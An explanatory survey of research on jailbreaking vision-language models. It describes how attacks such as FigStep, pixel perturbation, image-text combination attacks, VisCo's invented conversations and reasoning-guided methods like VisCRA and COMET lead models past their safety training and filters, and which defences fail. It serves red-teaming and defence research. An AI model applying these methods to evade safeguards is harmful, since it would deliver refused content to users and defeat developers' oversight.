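# Multi-turn and reasoning-guided jailbreaks of multimodal AI models, and how red teams test for them

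## How multimodal models read images and text, and how their safeguards work

A multimodal model is an AI model that takes in or produces more than one kind of data, such as text, images, audio or video. The most common kind, the vision-language model, accepts pictures and text and replies in text. For example, a user can attach a photograph of a circuit board and ask which part has burnt out. Developers train these models to refuse some requests, such as those for help with a crime. A jailbreak is an input, or a series of inputs, that gets a model to produce something its safety training should make it refuse. To find jailbreaks before hostile users do, developers and outside researchers practise red teaming, which means attacking a system with permission and recording where it fails.

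Developers have mostly used text to teach models to refuse harmful requests. Images reach the model by a different route, and the training carries over to them only partly.

### From pixels to words

*LRCP* (2026), a paper on making vision-language models more efficient, describes the three-part design that most current ones share. An image encoder turns the picture into vectors (lists of numbers) that summarise what each region shows. A projector converts those vectors into the format that the language model uses for words. The language model then writes the reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time.

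In Google's Gemma 3, for example, the image encoder has about 417 million parameters and takes an image of 896 by 896 pixels, according to *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026). The encoder cuts the image into a 64-by-64 grid of patches, each 14 by 14 pixels, and computes a vector for each of the 4,096 patches. The model then averages neighbouring vectors to shrink the grid to 16 by 16. It multiplies the resulting 256 vectors, called visual tokens, by a learned matrix (a linear projection) so that they match the length of the language model's own vectors, and places them in the prompt alongside the typed words.

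LLaVA, an open model introduced in *Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023), used the same simple projection. It multiplied the encoder's output Z by a learned matrix W to produce the visual tokens, H = W·Z. The overview *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026) describes other designs that feed the image vectors to the language model through additional attention layers. None of these designs has to convert the image into written words first, so a filter that searches the typed prompt for forbidden terms can't check the image.

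Both inputs then shape every token of the reply. If v stands for the visual tokens, t for the typed text and y₁, y₂, … for the tokens of the reply, the probability of the whole reply is a product:

P(y | v, t) = P(y₁ | v, t) × P(y₂ | v, t, y₁) × P(y₃ | v, t, y₁, y₂) × …

This formula has no separate term for refusal. The model refuses when a refusal is the likely way to begin its reply given v and t together, so changing the image can alter that likelihood even if the text stays the same. Each later factor also depends on the tokens already generated, and a reply that begins by complying tends to keep complying. *The Safety Reminder* (Tang, Xin and colleagues, 2025) tested two open models on two sets of harmful requests and found that, as the allowed reply length increased, warnings and refusals clustered near the end, after the harmful content had already appeared.

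### What each safeguard covers

Suppose a developer forbids its model to give out a recipe for onion soup, a harmless stand-in for harmful content. The developer can use several safeguards, which differ in the information they receive.

| Safeguard | What it works on | Where it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Safety training | Everything in the model's input, plus the reply so far | Kinds of input that were rare in training |
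| System instructions | The same, since the model reads them together with the user's input | Requests that the model does not connect with the instruction |
| Guard model on input | The typed text and, in some systems, the image | Images, if it screens only text; anything it cannot decode |
| Guard model on output | The reply, often together with the request | Replies that look harmless without the image or the earlier conversation |

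Safety training changes the model itself, usually by fine-tuning it on human or AI judgements of which replies are better. System instructions are text that the developer places ahead of the conversation. They are easy to add and don't change the model's parameters, but they work only if the model follows them. A guard model is a separate model that screens inputs or outputs for harmful content. *Which Image Property Carries the Jailbreak?* (Chen, Dawoud and colleagues, 2026) mentions one example, Llama Guard 3 Vision, which classifies both prompts and responses.

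A text guard on the input can catch a typed request for the soup recipe. If the user instead photographs a handwritten note asking for the recipe and types a polite request for help with the note, that guard receives only the typed text. A guard on the output receives the recipe itself and can block it in either case.

These safeguards have drawbacks. Tang and colleagues point out that safety fine-tuning can make a model worse at ordinary tasks, and that filtering is only as reliable as the model that does the judging. Strict settings also cause over-refusal, where a model refuses harmless requests because they resemble harmful ones.

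### How testers count a success

Testers call the model under test the target model. They send it an attack and pass the reply to a judge, the person or model that decides whether the attack worked. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of test cases in which the judge finds that it did. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MMJailBench*, a benchmark of 16,320 test cases, define it as

ASR = (1/N) × Σ 1[sᵢ ≥ 4]

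Here N is the number of responses and sᵢ is the judge's harmfulness score for response i, on a scale from 1 to 5. The bracketed term equals 1 when the score is at least 4, and 0 otherwise. If the judge gives 18 of 200 responses a score of 4 and 12 a score of 5, the attack success rate is 30/200, or 15%. If another 20 scored 3, lowering the threshold to 3 would raise the rate for the same 200 responses to 25%.

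The number of tries also affects the reported success rate. Chen and colleagues sent each request once in their main comparison of attacks. In *FigStep*, Gong, Ran and colleagues (2023) sent each request five times and counted a success if any reply was harmful. An attack that works on 20% of independent tries would score 20% with one try per request and about 67% (1 − 0.8⁵) with five. Two papers' rates are comparable only if they use the same requests, judge, threshold and number of tries, which is rare.

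### Competing objectives and mismatched generalisation

The two standard explanations of why jailbreaks work come from *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023), which studied text-only attacks on OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo and Anthropic's Claude v1.3.

Wei and colleagues call the first of these competing objectives. Developers train a model to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and be safe, and an attacker can write a prompt that makes these aims conflict. One of their attacks tells the model to begin its reply with eager agreement. Training rewards the model for following a harmless-looking instruction, and a refusal is unlikely to come after such an opening. The attack worked on GPT-4 for 22% of 32 harmful requests. When they replaced the eager opening with a plain greeting, the rate fell to 6%, so most of the effect came from the opening's content.

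The second failure mode is mismatched generalisation. Pretraining covers far more kinds of input than safety training does, so a model can understand requests in forms its safety training never included. Wei and colleagues' clearest example is Base64, a standard way of encoding data as letters and digits. Requests in Base64 drew harmful replies from GPT-4 in 34% of cases and from Claude v1.3 in 38%, against 3% and 0% for the same requests in plain English. GPT-3.5 Turbo, a weaker model, gave harmful replies in only 3% of cases and unclear ones in 91%, largely because it could not make sense of the encoded text. The stronger models were more vulnerable because they could read it. Wei and colleagues concluded that scale alone would not fix the problem, and that safeguards need to be about as capable as the model they protect. For example, a filter cannot flag a request written in Base64 if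 it cannot decode it.

Images fit this second explanation closely. Developers built many early vision-language models by attaching an image encoder to a language model that had already been through safety training. For MiniGPT-4, an open model from 2023, they trained only the layer connecting the two, so all of the language model's refusal training came before it received any images. The combined model could respond to images but had not been trained on which ones to refuse.

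In *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked for this gap inside ten open models by searching for neurons (single numerical units) that cause refusal. For harmful text, they found about 88 per model on average, under 0.01% of the total. When they held those neurons at values typical of safe requests, refusals fell by 9 to 33 percentage points on requests like those used to find the neurons. For harmful pictures, the same search found between zero and nine neurons per model, with no systematic effect. The pattern also held in the four models whose developers describe them as multimodal from the start, which suggests that late attachment of the encoder is not the only cause.

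*Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety* (2026) reports that a pattern of internal activity that makes a model refuse, identified from text alone, also works on images and videos. Its effectiveness varies between models and between layers of the same model. Without a correction for the difference between text and image inputs, it makes models refuse harmless requests.

Researchers disagree about how much an image affects whether a model refuses a request. Li and colleagues concluded that refusal depends primarily on the text of the request. Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models*, call that conclusion incorrect. They attached a plain white image to 655 harmful requests and 1,319 harmless ones that sound risky, and tested 17 open models in 22 settings (some models with their reasoning mode both off and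 on). The image clearly changed the general readiness to refuse in 17 settings, increasing it in ten and reducing it in seven. Qwen3-VL-2B's refusal rate on the harmless requests rose from 40.0% to 74.1%, while the refusal rate of one version of LLaVA-1.5 on the harmful requests fell from 61.8% to 29.3%.

Much of the disagreement probably comes from the choice of requests. Li and colleagues used plainly harmful requests, which half of their models refused more than 90% of the time whatever the picture, and this left little room for the picture to change the refusal rate. Their results still include shifts of the kind Zhang and colleagues describe. A blank image raised refusals of direct harmful requests from 85.6% to 95.6% in Qwen3-VL-2B and lowered them from 79.2% to 71.8% in GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking. The text decides most clear-cut cases, but for borderline requests, and for models with weaker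 safety training, a refusal rate measured on text alone may not hold once a user attaches a picture.

### The image attacks of 2023 and 2024

The earliest attacks through images used perturbation, in which an attacker computes small changes to an ordinary picture's pixels that make a harmful reply more likely. The survey *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (Jain, Arık and Thakur, 2026) presents this as an optimisation problem in which the attacker chooses the change δ to the input X that maximises the probability of harmful content in the model's output for X + δ, while keeping the size of δ below a limit so that it is hard to notice. The method came from research on fooling image classifiers. It suits pixels better than words because an attacker can change a pixel's value slightly but can only swap one word for another.

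Computing the changes directly requires access to the model's parameters, which outsiders have only for open models. To attack a closed commercial model, an attacker must either send it many queries or prepare the picture on an open model and hope it also works on the closed one.

FigStep, which Gong and colleagues published in November 2023, put the forbidden request into a picture as ordinary printed text and paired the picture with a neutral typed instruction to act on what it showed. Such a picture is a wrapper image, meaning that it only carries a request, which software could recover as text. On 500 harmful questions and six open models, the attack succeeded in 82.5% of cases on average, against 44.8% when the same questions were typed. The difference was clearest where the underlying language model had strong safety training. The success rate rose from 23.8% to 82.6% on a version of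 MiniGPT-4 built on Meta's Llama 2, but only from 83.4% to 85.2% on a version built on the poorly protected Vicuna-13B. The rate on CogVLM rose from 8.2% to 87.0%, but its low starting figure came mostly from the model failing to understand questions that arrived without a picture.

Two further experiments, on 50 questions, separate the effect of the picture from that of the wording. When the whole attack was typed, it succeeded 60% of the time on LLaVA-1.5, 30% on MiniGPT-4 and 0% on CogVLM. Moving the request into the picture raised those rates to 92%, 90% and 82%, which is an example of mismatched generalisation. But when the picture showed only the bare question and a typed line asked the model to answer it, the rates were just 0%, 26% and 4%. FigStep's typed instruction gave the model a task to complete, and the resulting tendency to follow instructions looks much like Wei and colleagues'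 competing objectives.

### Why newer models often resist text in images

Chen and colleagues ran FigStep again in 2026, on 313 harmful requests and five models released in 2024 and 2025. It succeeded in 0% of cases on GPT-4o, 1% on Claude Sonnet 4.5, 13% on Qwen3-VL-8B and 29% on Gemma-3-4B, but 73% on GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking. The size of the drop since 2023 is uncertain because the requests, the judge and the number of tries all differ from those used then.

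Wang and colleagues found something similar across 16 models in August 2026. Harmful instructions succeeded in 50.70% of cases as typed text and in 40.59% as text in an image. Misreading accounts for little of the difference, since the rates were 50.89% and 42.34% after the researchers excluded responses in which the model had misunderstood the input.

The most likely reason is that these models read printed text well enough that it triggers the refusals they learned from typed text. Li and colleagues paired images with one fixed, neutral question. The ten models they tested refused between 61% and 100% of the time when the image contained harmful text, and between 10% and 93% when it was a harmful picture without words. GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking, the model on which FigStep still worked, had the lowest refusal rate in both conditions and also for harmful requests in plain text. Developers can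 also add examples of images containing harmful text to safety training, or run text-recognition software on each image and check the result. Companies disclose too little about their systems for outsiders to know how much each measure contributes.

A model that resists plain printed text may still fail when the text is disguised. Chen and colleagues also tested an attack called MML, which distorts or encodes the text in the image in a way that the model can undo. GPT-4o, which had fully resisted FigStep, gave harmful replies to more than 80% of these requests, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 stayed at 2% or below. As with FigStep, the request is still text, so a guard that can decode it could screen it like any other text. Screening the text is not enough when the content of the picture is itself part of the harm.

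## Requests that become harmful only when image and text are read together

Asking how to serve a dish is harmless if the attached photo shows fresh food, but not if the food has spoiled. Asking for a description of the dish is harmless in both cases. Zhang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) use this example in *Unimodal Shortcuts and Joint Scene-Intent Dependence in Vision-Language Safety Representations* to show that harm can depend on how the image and the text relate.

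| | Request: describe the dish | Request: explain how to serve it |
|---|---|---|
| Photograph of fresh food | Harmless | Harmless |
| Photograph of spoiled food | Harmless | Harmful |

A filter that receives only the photograph must treat both requests in the bottom row the same way, so it either misses the harmful one or blocks the harmless one. A filter that receives only the text has the same problem with the right-hand column. Each filter can therefore classify at most three of the four cases correctly.

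Filters fail on these requests when each one decides alone. A rule that blocks a request when the photograph shows a hazard and the text asks for an action gets all four cases right, even if separate programs examine the two inputs. Zhang, Qiu and colleagues tested something close to this on two open models, Qwen3-VL-8B and SmolVLM2-2.2B. They arranged cases in groups of four like those in the table and trained simple classifiers on the models' internal activity to identify the harmful case. A classifier restricted to one input can succeed in at most half of the groups. Classifiers that used the activity produced by picture and text together succeeded in 95.8% and 93.0% of groups. When the researchers processed the two inputs separately and then combined the results, the classifiers still succeeded in 93.0% and 85.9%.

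That result doesn't yet give developers a usable filter, because similar classifiers did little better than guessing when the researchers moved them from one benchmark to another. *COMIC* (2026) proposes a different check, which first works out what the request refers to.

### Models can describe both parts and miss the combination

*Learning to Reason About Implicit Multimodal Harm* (Saha, Suresh and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models detect this kind of harm. Its benchmark has 1,630 captioned pictures, 659 of which are harmful only because of how the caption and picture combine. In one, banknotes emerge from a small machine above a caption about looking "like a million bucks". A model described the machine and the idiom correctly but missed the reference to counterfeiting and called the combination harmless.

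Six open models scored between 45.9 and 67.3 on a scale where guessing gives about 50, and GPT-5.5 scored 81.1. The open models improved by 17.5 points on average when the researchers had them describe the picture and the caption before considering them together. Their written explanations also suggest that they had trouble combining the two. At least 87.5% of the explanations described each part adequately, but only 52% to 76%, depending on the model and the instructions, explained why the combination was harmful. When the researchers changed only the caption so that the correct answer reversed, no model judged both versions correctly in more than 35% of pairs.

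Labelling a meme is a different task from refusing a request, so these scores are not attack success rates. The open models also lost many points by labelling harmless pairs as harmful, which in a chatbot would appear as over-refusal. *Safe Alone, Unsafe Together* (2026) tested sets of individually harmless pictures and found that models both missed harmful sets and flagged harmless ones. A moderation model trained for this task judged 91% of the sets correctly, but it still sometimes inferred a harmful story from a harmless set.

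### Early attacks built from harmless-looking parts

In *Jailbreak in pieces*, Shayegani, Dong and Abu-Ghazaleh (2023) split a harmful request into a vague typed question and a picture that supplied its subject. They altered the pixels of an ordinary-looking picture until the image encoder gave it almost the same vector as a picture of something forbidden. A person would see nothing wrong, but the language model received vectors that represented the forbidden subject. The method required access only to the image encoder, which is often public even when the language model is not.

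Three people judged the replies to 6,400 queries, split between the open models LLaVA and LLaMA-Adapter V2. When the altered picture matched the vector of another picture, the attack succeeded in 85% to 87% of cases on LLaVA and 60% to 63% on LLaMA-Adapter V2. When it matched the vector of a written phrase, the success rate was below 1% on both models. The encoder places pictures and text in separate regions of its vector space, and Shayegani and colleagues suspect that a picture pushed towards the text region no longer resembles anything the model can interpret.

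A picture could be paired with many different questions, and vice versa, so ten of each would give an attacker a hundred combinations. Shayegani and colleagues therefore asked whether training a model to be safe on each input type separately could ever make the whole model safe. Their attack is not the purest example of harm that appears only in combination, because the picture was harmless only to human eyes, and a check on the encoder's output could in principle detect it.

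*Safe + Safe = Unsafe?* (Cui, Deng and colleagues, 2024) used unaltered pictures, starting with ordinary ones that a commercial filter, Google Cloud Vision, had rated safe. An automated attacker added a second picture linked to a harmful topic, asked the target model about the two together and continued the conversation from its reply. GPT-4o's replies averaged 4.45 on a harmfulness scale from 0 to 5, compared with 4.48 when the attack started from dangerous pictures, so the safety rating of the first picture made almost no difference. On MM-SafetyBench, the existing benchmark that supplied the dangerous pictures, the attack succeeded against GPT-4o in 88.6% of cases.

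Cui and colleagues attribute part of this to overinterpretation, in which the model looks for a connection between its inputs and infers a harmful one that appears in none of them. They tested the added picture and the conversation each alone on GPT-4o to separate their effects.

| Added picture | Continued conversation | Average harmfulness (0 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | 0.67 |
| Yes | No | 2.45 |
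| No | Yes | 2.16 |
| Yes | Yes | 4.45 |

The picture alone raised the score by 1.78 points, and the conversation alone by nearly as much (1.49). Together they raised it by 3.78, somewhat more than the sum of their separate effects. The typed questions also alluded to danger in general terms, so the inputs were less innocent than the paper's title suggests.

### Wrapper images and basis images

*Visual Exclusivity Attacks* (Zhang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) classifies attacks by what the picture contributes. FigStep's pictures of printed requests are wrapper images, since software can recover the text. The paper also counts pictures with altered pixels as wrappers, because the attack doesn't depend on the model reasoning about what the picture shows. With a basis image, the harm depends on the picture's content, which no short text description can replace.

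Suppose a developer forbids its model to solve mazes. A user could photograph a note that describes a maze in words and asks for the solution. The photograph is only a wrapper for text, so a text filter could handle the request once software had transcribed it. Another user could attach a drawing of a large maze and type "Where does the red door lead?" The request to solve a maze appears only when the drawing and the question are read together. Transcription would not help the filter here, because the answer depends on how the walls in the drawing connect.

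An image's role as a wrapper or a basis doesn't determine whether it looks harmless. *Transfer Safety Awareness for Cross-Modal Safety Drift in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) uses SₜSᵢ → U for safe text and a safe image that produce an unsafe result. It places FigStep under SₜUᵢ → U, safe text with an unsafe image, because FigStep's image carries the harmful request. Basis images can fall into either group. A circuit diagram usually looks harmless on its own, but a drawing of a weapon may trigger an image filter.

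### The Visual Exclusivity definition

Zhang, Ge and colleagues use the term Visual Exclusivity for cases in which a harmful goal requires a basis image. Each case has an image I, a typed query q (which may run over several turns) and a harmful goal g. A judge J returns 1 if a reply achieves the goal and 0 otherwise. M_text is a strong text-only model, M_mm is a multimodal model, and E is the average over repeated trials. A case qualifies if it meets three conditions.

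1. Text insufficiency: E[J(M_text(q′))] ≈ 0, where q′ ranges over a set of paraphrases of q. However the user words the question, text alone doesn't achieve the goal.
2. Visual sufficiency: E[J(M_mm(I, q))] ≫ 0. With the image, a capable multimodal model can achieve it.
3. Non-textual irreducibility: E[J(M_text(q′ ⊕ D_L(I)))] ≈ 0, where D_L(I) is a text description of the image no longer than L = 512 tokens, and ⊕ means that the question and the description go into the same prompt. A detailed caption does not make up for the missing image.

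The maze drawing meets the first condition because nobody can say where the red door leads without seeing the maze. It meets the second if some model can trace the path, and the third if the text-only model can only guess the answer from a caption such as "a large square maze with a red door and four exits". FigStep fails the third condition because a transcript of its image contains the whole request. A diagram with printed labels can still qualify if the goal depends on how the labelled parts relate and not just on their names.

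The third condition needs a length limit because a long enough text can reproduce any digital picture exactly by listing the colour of every pixel. Zhang, Ge and colleagues set the limit at 512 tokens, roughly 380 English words, and justify it only by describing that length as detailed but finite. A maze of n by n squares has 2n(n − 1) places where an inner wall could stand. If a description uses one token for each, a 16-by-16 maze takes 480 tokens and a 17-by-17 maze takes 544. A text-only model that can work from such a description could solve the smaller maze within the limit but not the larger one, though solving either would break the developer's rule.

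The description's content matters as much as its length. "The red door leads to the north exit" is a short description of the maze, but it makes the drawing unnecessary. If D_L(I) could be any description, no question with a short answer would satisfy the third condition. The definition therefore makes sense only if D_L(I) is a general caption, written by someone who has not already worked out the answer. On that reading, 512 tokens is a reasonable estimate of the length of caption a practical filter might produce, but the exact number is arbitrary. Testers could learn more by repeating the test at several lengths, such as 128, 512 and 2,048 tokens, and reporting the length at which the text-only model begins to succeed.

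Zhang, Ge and colleagues argue that filters that screen captions cannot stop these attacks, because a caption loses the structural detail that the harm requires. This doesn't follow from the definition, because a filter only has to recognise a forbidden request, which takes much less information than fulfilling it. The caption "A large square maze with a red door", read next to the user's question, is enough to show that the user wants a maze solved. Caption filters should fail mainly when the topic is hard to recognise, as with a circuit diagram whose purpose is not obvious.

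### Building and checking VE-Safety

VE-Safety, the benchmark that accompanies the definition, contains 440 cases hand-picked from public websites. The pictures include schematics, circuit diagrams, floor plans, chemical formulas and medical images. The cases are spread unevenly across 15 categories drawn from OpenAI's and Meta's usage policies, with 164 in illegal activity and 58 in physical harm. The same typed question often appears with several different pictures.

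Human reviewers inspected every candidate and discarded those in which reading the text inside the picture was enough. Zhang, Ge and colleagues then tested the definition's two text conditions, using Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the text-only model and ten paraphrases per question. The questions alone achieved the harmful goal in none of the 440 cases. Adding captions of up to 512 tokens, also written by Claude Sonnet 4.5, did not produce harmful replies either. Three annotators then examined 100 random cases and all agreed that 96 met the definition. At that rate, about 18 of the 440 would not get a unanimous verdict.

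The zero success rate for text alone is weaker evidence than it looks. Claude Sonnet 4.5 has had extensive safety training, so it may have failed because it refused or because it lacked the picture, and the success rate doesn't distinguish the two. It may also have left sensitive details out of the captions. Repeating the test with a model without refusal training would settle this. The main experiments also counted a reply as a success only if it gave specific instructions derived from the picture. If the text-only check used the same rule, a reply written without the picture could hardly have passed.

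Most of the models Zhang, Ge and colleagues tested refused these requests when asked directly. On 320 of the cases, direct requests succeeded 0.6% of the time on GPT-5, 8.4% on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 27.2% on the open model InternVL3-8B. An automated attacker that plans whole conversations raised the rate for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 46.3%. VE-Safety has no harmless counterparts to its cases, so a model that refused to discuss any technical drawing would get a perfect score.

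Checking that the text alone does not reveal the harm matters because earlier benchmarks often lacked this check. *VLSBench* (2024) reported that the typed questions in popular multimodal safety tests often revealed the harm in the picture. Models trained to refuse based on text alone could therefore do well. Zhang, Qiu and colleagues found that images alone also predicted the right label in all five public benchmarks they examined. In MSSBench, each of the 578 pictures appeared with more than one request, but its label never changed. In MMSafeAware, simple colour statistics perfectly separated harmful from harmless cases.

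Their remedy is to require that the label depend on both inputs. If Y is the label, I the image and U the user's request, they ask for

I(Y; I | U) > 0 and I(Y; U | I) > 0

where I(· ; · | ·) is conditional mutual information, a measure of how much one thing reveals about another once a third is known. The image must still tell you something about the label after you know the request, and the request must still tell you something after you know the image. The food example meets both requirements. *UnifiedAttack* (2026), a benchmark for models that generate text and pictures together, uses a looser test. A language model judges in advance whether adding pictures would make the result more harmful than text alone.

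### Comparing picture attacks with text versions

Azulay, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbreaking Vision-Language Models Through the Visual Modality*, tested whether the same hidden request works better in pictures or in text. They took 159 harmful requests from HarmBench, a public test set, and hid the harmful terms in four ways. The first method used a code of symbols with a key. The second showed a scene with a harmless object in place of the relevant one, as a banana on a charging stand would suggest a phone. The third swapped a word on an object such as a book cover, and the fourth turned each term into a visual riddle. They also built a text version of each method.

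The table gives success rates in per cent, first for the picture version and then for the text version. An attack counted as successful if any of five tries worked or, for the riddles, if any tested combination of them worked. The swapped-object and swapped-word attacks share one text version.

| Target model | Symbol code | Swapped object | Swapped word | Riddle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 40.9 / 10.7 | 4.1 / 8.1 | 12.9 / 8.1 | 13.8 / 39.6 |
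| GPT-5.2 | 8.2 / 5.7 | 11.5 / 16.9 | 14.4 / 16.9 | 13.2 / 24.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 97.5 / 89.3 | 52.0 / 58.8 | 32.8 / 58.8 | 52.2 / 67.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14.5 / 15.1 | 45.6 / 19.0 | 48.6 / 19.0 | 6.3 / not reported |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 87.4 / 84.9 | 41.1 / 39.0 | 58.1 / 39.0 | 38.4 / 62.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 86.2 / 86.8 | 35.6 / 29.5 | 51.5 / 29.5 | 29.6 / 51.6 |

The gap between picture and text attacks varies with the model and the method, so the results do not support a general weakness to pictures. Across the whole table, the picture version had the higher success rate in only 11 of 23 comparisons, and the riddles always worked better as text. The best-known result is the symbol code on Claude Haiku 4.5, which succeeded in 40.9% of cases as pictures and 10.7% as text, or 15.1% and 4.4% with a single try. Azulay and colleagues see this as evidence that safety training on text does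 not automatically carry over to pictures. That seems right for this model and this code.

Many of the attacks failed because the model misunderstood them. Across all tries with the symbol code, Claude Haiku 4.5 refused 95.2% of the text versions but only 45.8% of the picture versions. Most of that difference did not lead to harmful replies, because the model misunderstood 37.2% of the picture versions, compared with 0.6% of the text ones. Azulay and colleagues warn that such attacks may become stronger as models get better at interpreting images.

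As Zhang, Ge and colleagues define the terms, these pictures are closer to wrappers than to basis images, because each attack also has a text version that often works. FigStep, a simpler wrapper, still works against some models. In the same tests, it succeeded within five tries in 45.9% of cases on Claude Haiku 4.5 and 49.1% on Qwen3-VL-235B, but in only 3.8% on GPT-5.2.

To look for a cause, Azulay and colleagues measured a pattern of internal activity associated with refusal in Qwen3-VL-32B. This pattern was strongest for harmful text, weaker for harmful pictures and much weaker when an innocent object had replaced the harmful one. In a smaller model, Qwen3-VL-8B, they estimated which words each layer favoured for 20 pictures before and after such a swap. After the swap, words for the dangerous object still ranked high in the later layers, and words for the innocent object recovered only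 in the last layer. They tentatively suggest that the model infers the hidden meaning from the scene, but the refusal mechanism responds mainly to what the picture literally shows.

The evidence for this is thin. The two measurements come from different models, and the researchers did not alter the internal activity to see whether refusals returned. The refusal pattern also weakened when they made the equivalent swap in text, so the effect may occur with indirect requests in general.

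In a test of one defence, a small guard model, Qwen3Guard-Stream-0.6B, screened the replies to the symbol-code attack. It flagged most of the harmful replies and rarely flagged refusals. Such a guard would probably help less with basis images, where a reply can consist of directions that make sense only beside the picture. For example, "Turn left twice, then right" gives a text-only guard little evidence that the model has solved a maze.

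## How a model's own reasoning is led to rebuild a refused request

A user can leave out part of a forbidden request and give the model a task that makes it fill in the missing part. In reasoning-guided elicitation, the user leads the model through plausible inference steps that end in content it would refuse if asked directly.

Suppose again that a developer forbids its model to give out a recipe for onion soup. A user sends a drawing of a kitchen with onions, stock and grated cheese, in which a notebook hides the pot. The user then asks the model to work out what the cook is making and finish the cook's notes. Nothing in the message names the soup, but the model infers the dish from the ingredients and writes out the recipe to finish the notes.

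Let v and t stand for the image and the typed text, as before, r for the reasoning that the model writes first, and y for its answer. Then

P(r, y | v, t) = P(r | v, t) × P(y | v, t, r)

A filter on the input examines only v and t, but the words "onion soup" first appear in r. Although the input contains enough information for the model to identify the soup, a much weaker filter may fail to make the same inference, as with requests in Base64. A guard that reads r or y has an easier job because the model has already made the inference.

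*Red-teaming the Multimodal Reasoning* (Yan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence that input checks miss such requests. DALL-E 3, an OpenAI image generator with its own safeguards, drew all the pictures requested for the paper's attack, COMET, compared with 4% to 8% of those for an earlier attack. Telling the target models to check the image and text together for harmful intent lowered COMET's average success rate on four models only from 97% to 93%.

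### What the model has to infer

The main published attacks of this kind differ in what they leave out. VisCRA (Sima, Cong and colleagues, 2025) covers part of a picture and has the model infer what is underneath. VRSA (Zhao, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) spreads a request over a series of pictures, like the panels of a comic, and has the model work out what they mean together.

*Visual Contextual Attack* (Miao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) describes VisCo, an attack that pairs a picture with an invented conversation about it, including replies the model never wrote. The last question seems to continue that conversation, and the model works out what it refers to from the picture and the earlier turns. COMET replaces the revealing terms in a request with indirect descriptions, some of which refer to objects in a picture. The model must resolve several of these in turn to identify the subject of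 the question.

The table compares each attack with another that the same researchers ran on the same model. HADES is a set of 750 harmful requests with pictures designed to reinforce them, and SafeBench is the question set from the FigStep paper.

| Attack | What the model infers | Test set | Target model | Comparison attack | This attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VisCRA | The covered part of a picture | HADES | GPT-4o | 9.6% | 56.6% |
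| VRSA | What a series of pictures adds up to | SafeBench, 7 categories | GPT-4o | 41.1% | 61.1% |
| VisCo | What a question refers to, given a picture and an invented conversation | MM-SafetyBench | GPT-4o | 22.2% | 85.0% |
| COMET | What a chain of descriptions and picture clues refers to | SafeBench, 7 categories | GPT-4.1 | 40% | 96% |

These rates can't be used to rank the attacks, because the tests differed. VisCo and COMET had five tries per request. Miao and colleagues counted a reply as a success only if it got the top harmfulness score of 5, Zhao and colleagues also accepted a 4, and Sima and colleagues used a guard model to judge success. VisCRA was tested on the November 2024 release of GPT-4o, and VRSA on the August 2024 release.

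Newer models were vulnerable too. VRSA succeeded in 52.3% of cases on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 60.0% on Gemini 2.5 Pro. COMET succeeded on 84% of a set of 50 requests with Claude Haiku 4.5 and 92% with Gemini 2.5 Pro. All the models in these four papers date from 2025 or earlier.

### Which parts of the attacks matter

To find which parts of VisCRA produce its effect, Sima and colleagues ran the attack with some parts removed, a method called ablation. They tested it on two open reasoning models, which are trained to write out intermediate steps before answering. The table gives success rates for the self-harm category of HADES.

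| Setup | LLaVA-CoT | MM-Eureka-Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Original HADES attack | 18.7% | 17.3% |
| Part of the picture covered | 30.0% | 21.3% |
| Step-by-step reasoning requested | 41.3% | 48.0% |
| Both | 50.3% | 50.0% |
| Full VisCRA | 68.7% | 64.7% |

The request for reasoning mattered much more than the covered region, and the choice of region mattered less than one might expect. On GPT-4o, the full attack raised the success rate in this category from 6.7% to 53.3%, and covering a random region instead still raised it to 38.0%.

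Although VisCRA covers part of the image, the benchmark's harmful instruction remains in the typed prompt, and any words printed in the picture stay visible. The model can therefore often identify the request without inferring what is covered, and a filter that reads both kinds of text can check them for harmful content.

COMET's results also suggest that the wording matters more than the picture. In a test of 50 requests on GPT-4.1, the indirect wording alone succeeded in 66% of cases, the picture clues alone in 42%, and a made-up test scenario that encourages detailed answers, also alone, in 24%. This fits Azulay and colleagues' finding that the riddles they tested always worked better as text. But Yan and colleagues did not remove one part at a time from the full attack, so their results don't show how close the wording and the scenario together would come to the full attack's 96% without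 the picture clues.

Miao and colleagues ran the VisCo ablation on GPT-4o with 50 requests and one try each. The full attack succeeded in 50% of cases, while the final question succeeded in 36% without the invented conversation. The difference is seven requests and could be partly due to chance. More invented turns seemed to help, with success rates of 42% for two, 50% for three and 54% for four.

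With five tries per request, VisCo succeeded on 76% of the same 50 requests. If every request had the same 50% chance on each independent try, five tries would have succeeded on about 97% (1 − 0.5⁵). The lower figure suggests that the attack consistently fails against GPT-4o on some requests and succeeds easily on others.

VRSA's ablation used 50 requests about illegal activities, also on GPT-4o. A basic series of pictures succeeded in 48% of cases. Choosing a more fitting scene raised this to 58%, connecting the steps more coherently raised it to 62%, and checking that each picture matched its description raised it to 66%. The last two gains were two requests each. In the main results, the pictures were accompanied by their descriptions as printed text, so the main results don't show what the pictures contribute alone.

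### Whether reasoning makes models less safe

*SafeMLRM* (Fang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared five open multimodal reasoning models with the four ordinary models they were built on. The tests included plain typed requests and two kinds of image attack. The reasoning models gave harmful replies in 59.5% of cases and the base models in 28.2%, a difference of 31.3 percentage points. (The abstract gives the increase as 37.44% and does not explain the discrepancy.) The gap was still 25.9 points when the judge considered only the final answers, so harmful text in the visible reasoning explains little of it. One reasoning model, Mulberry-Llama, was 4.8 points safer than its base model.

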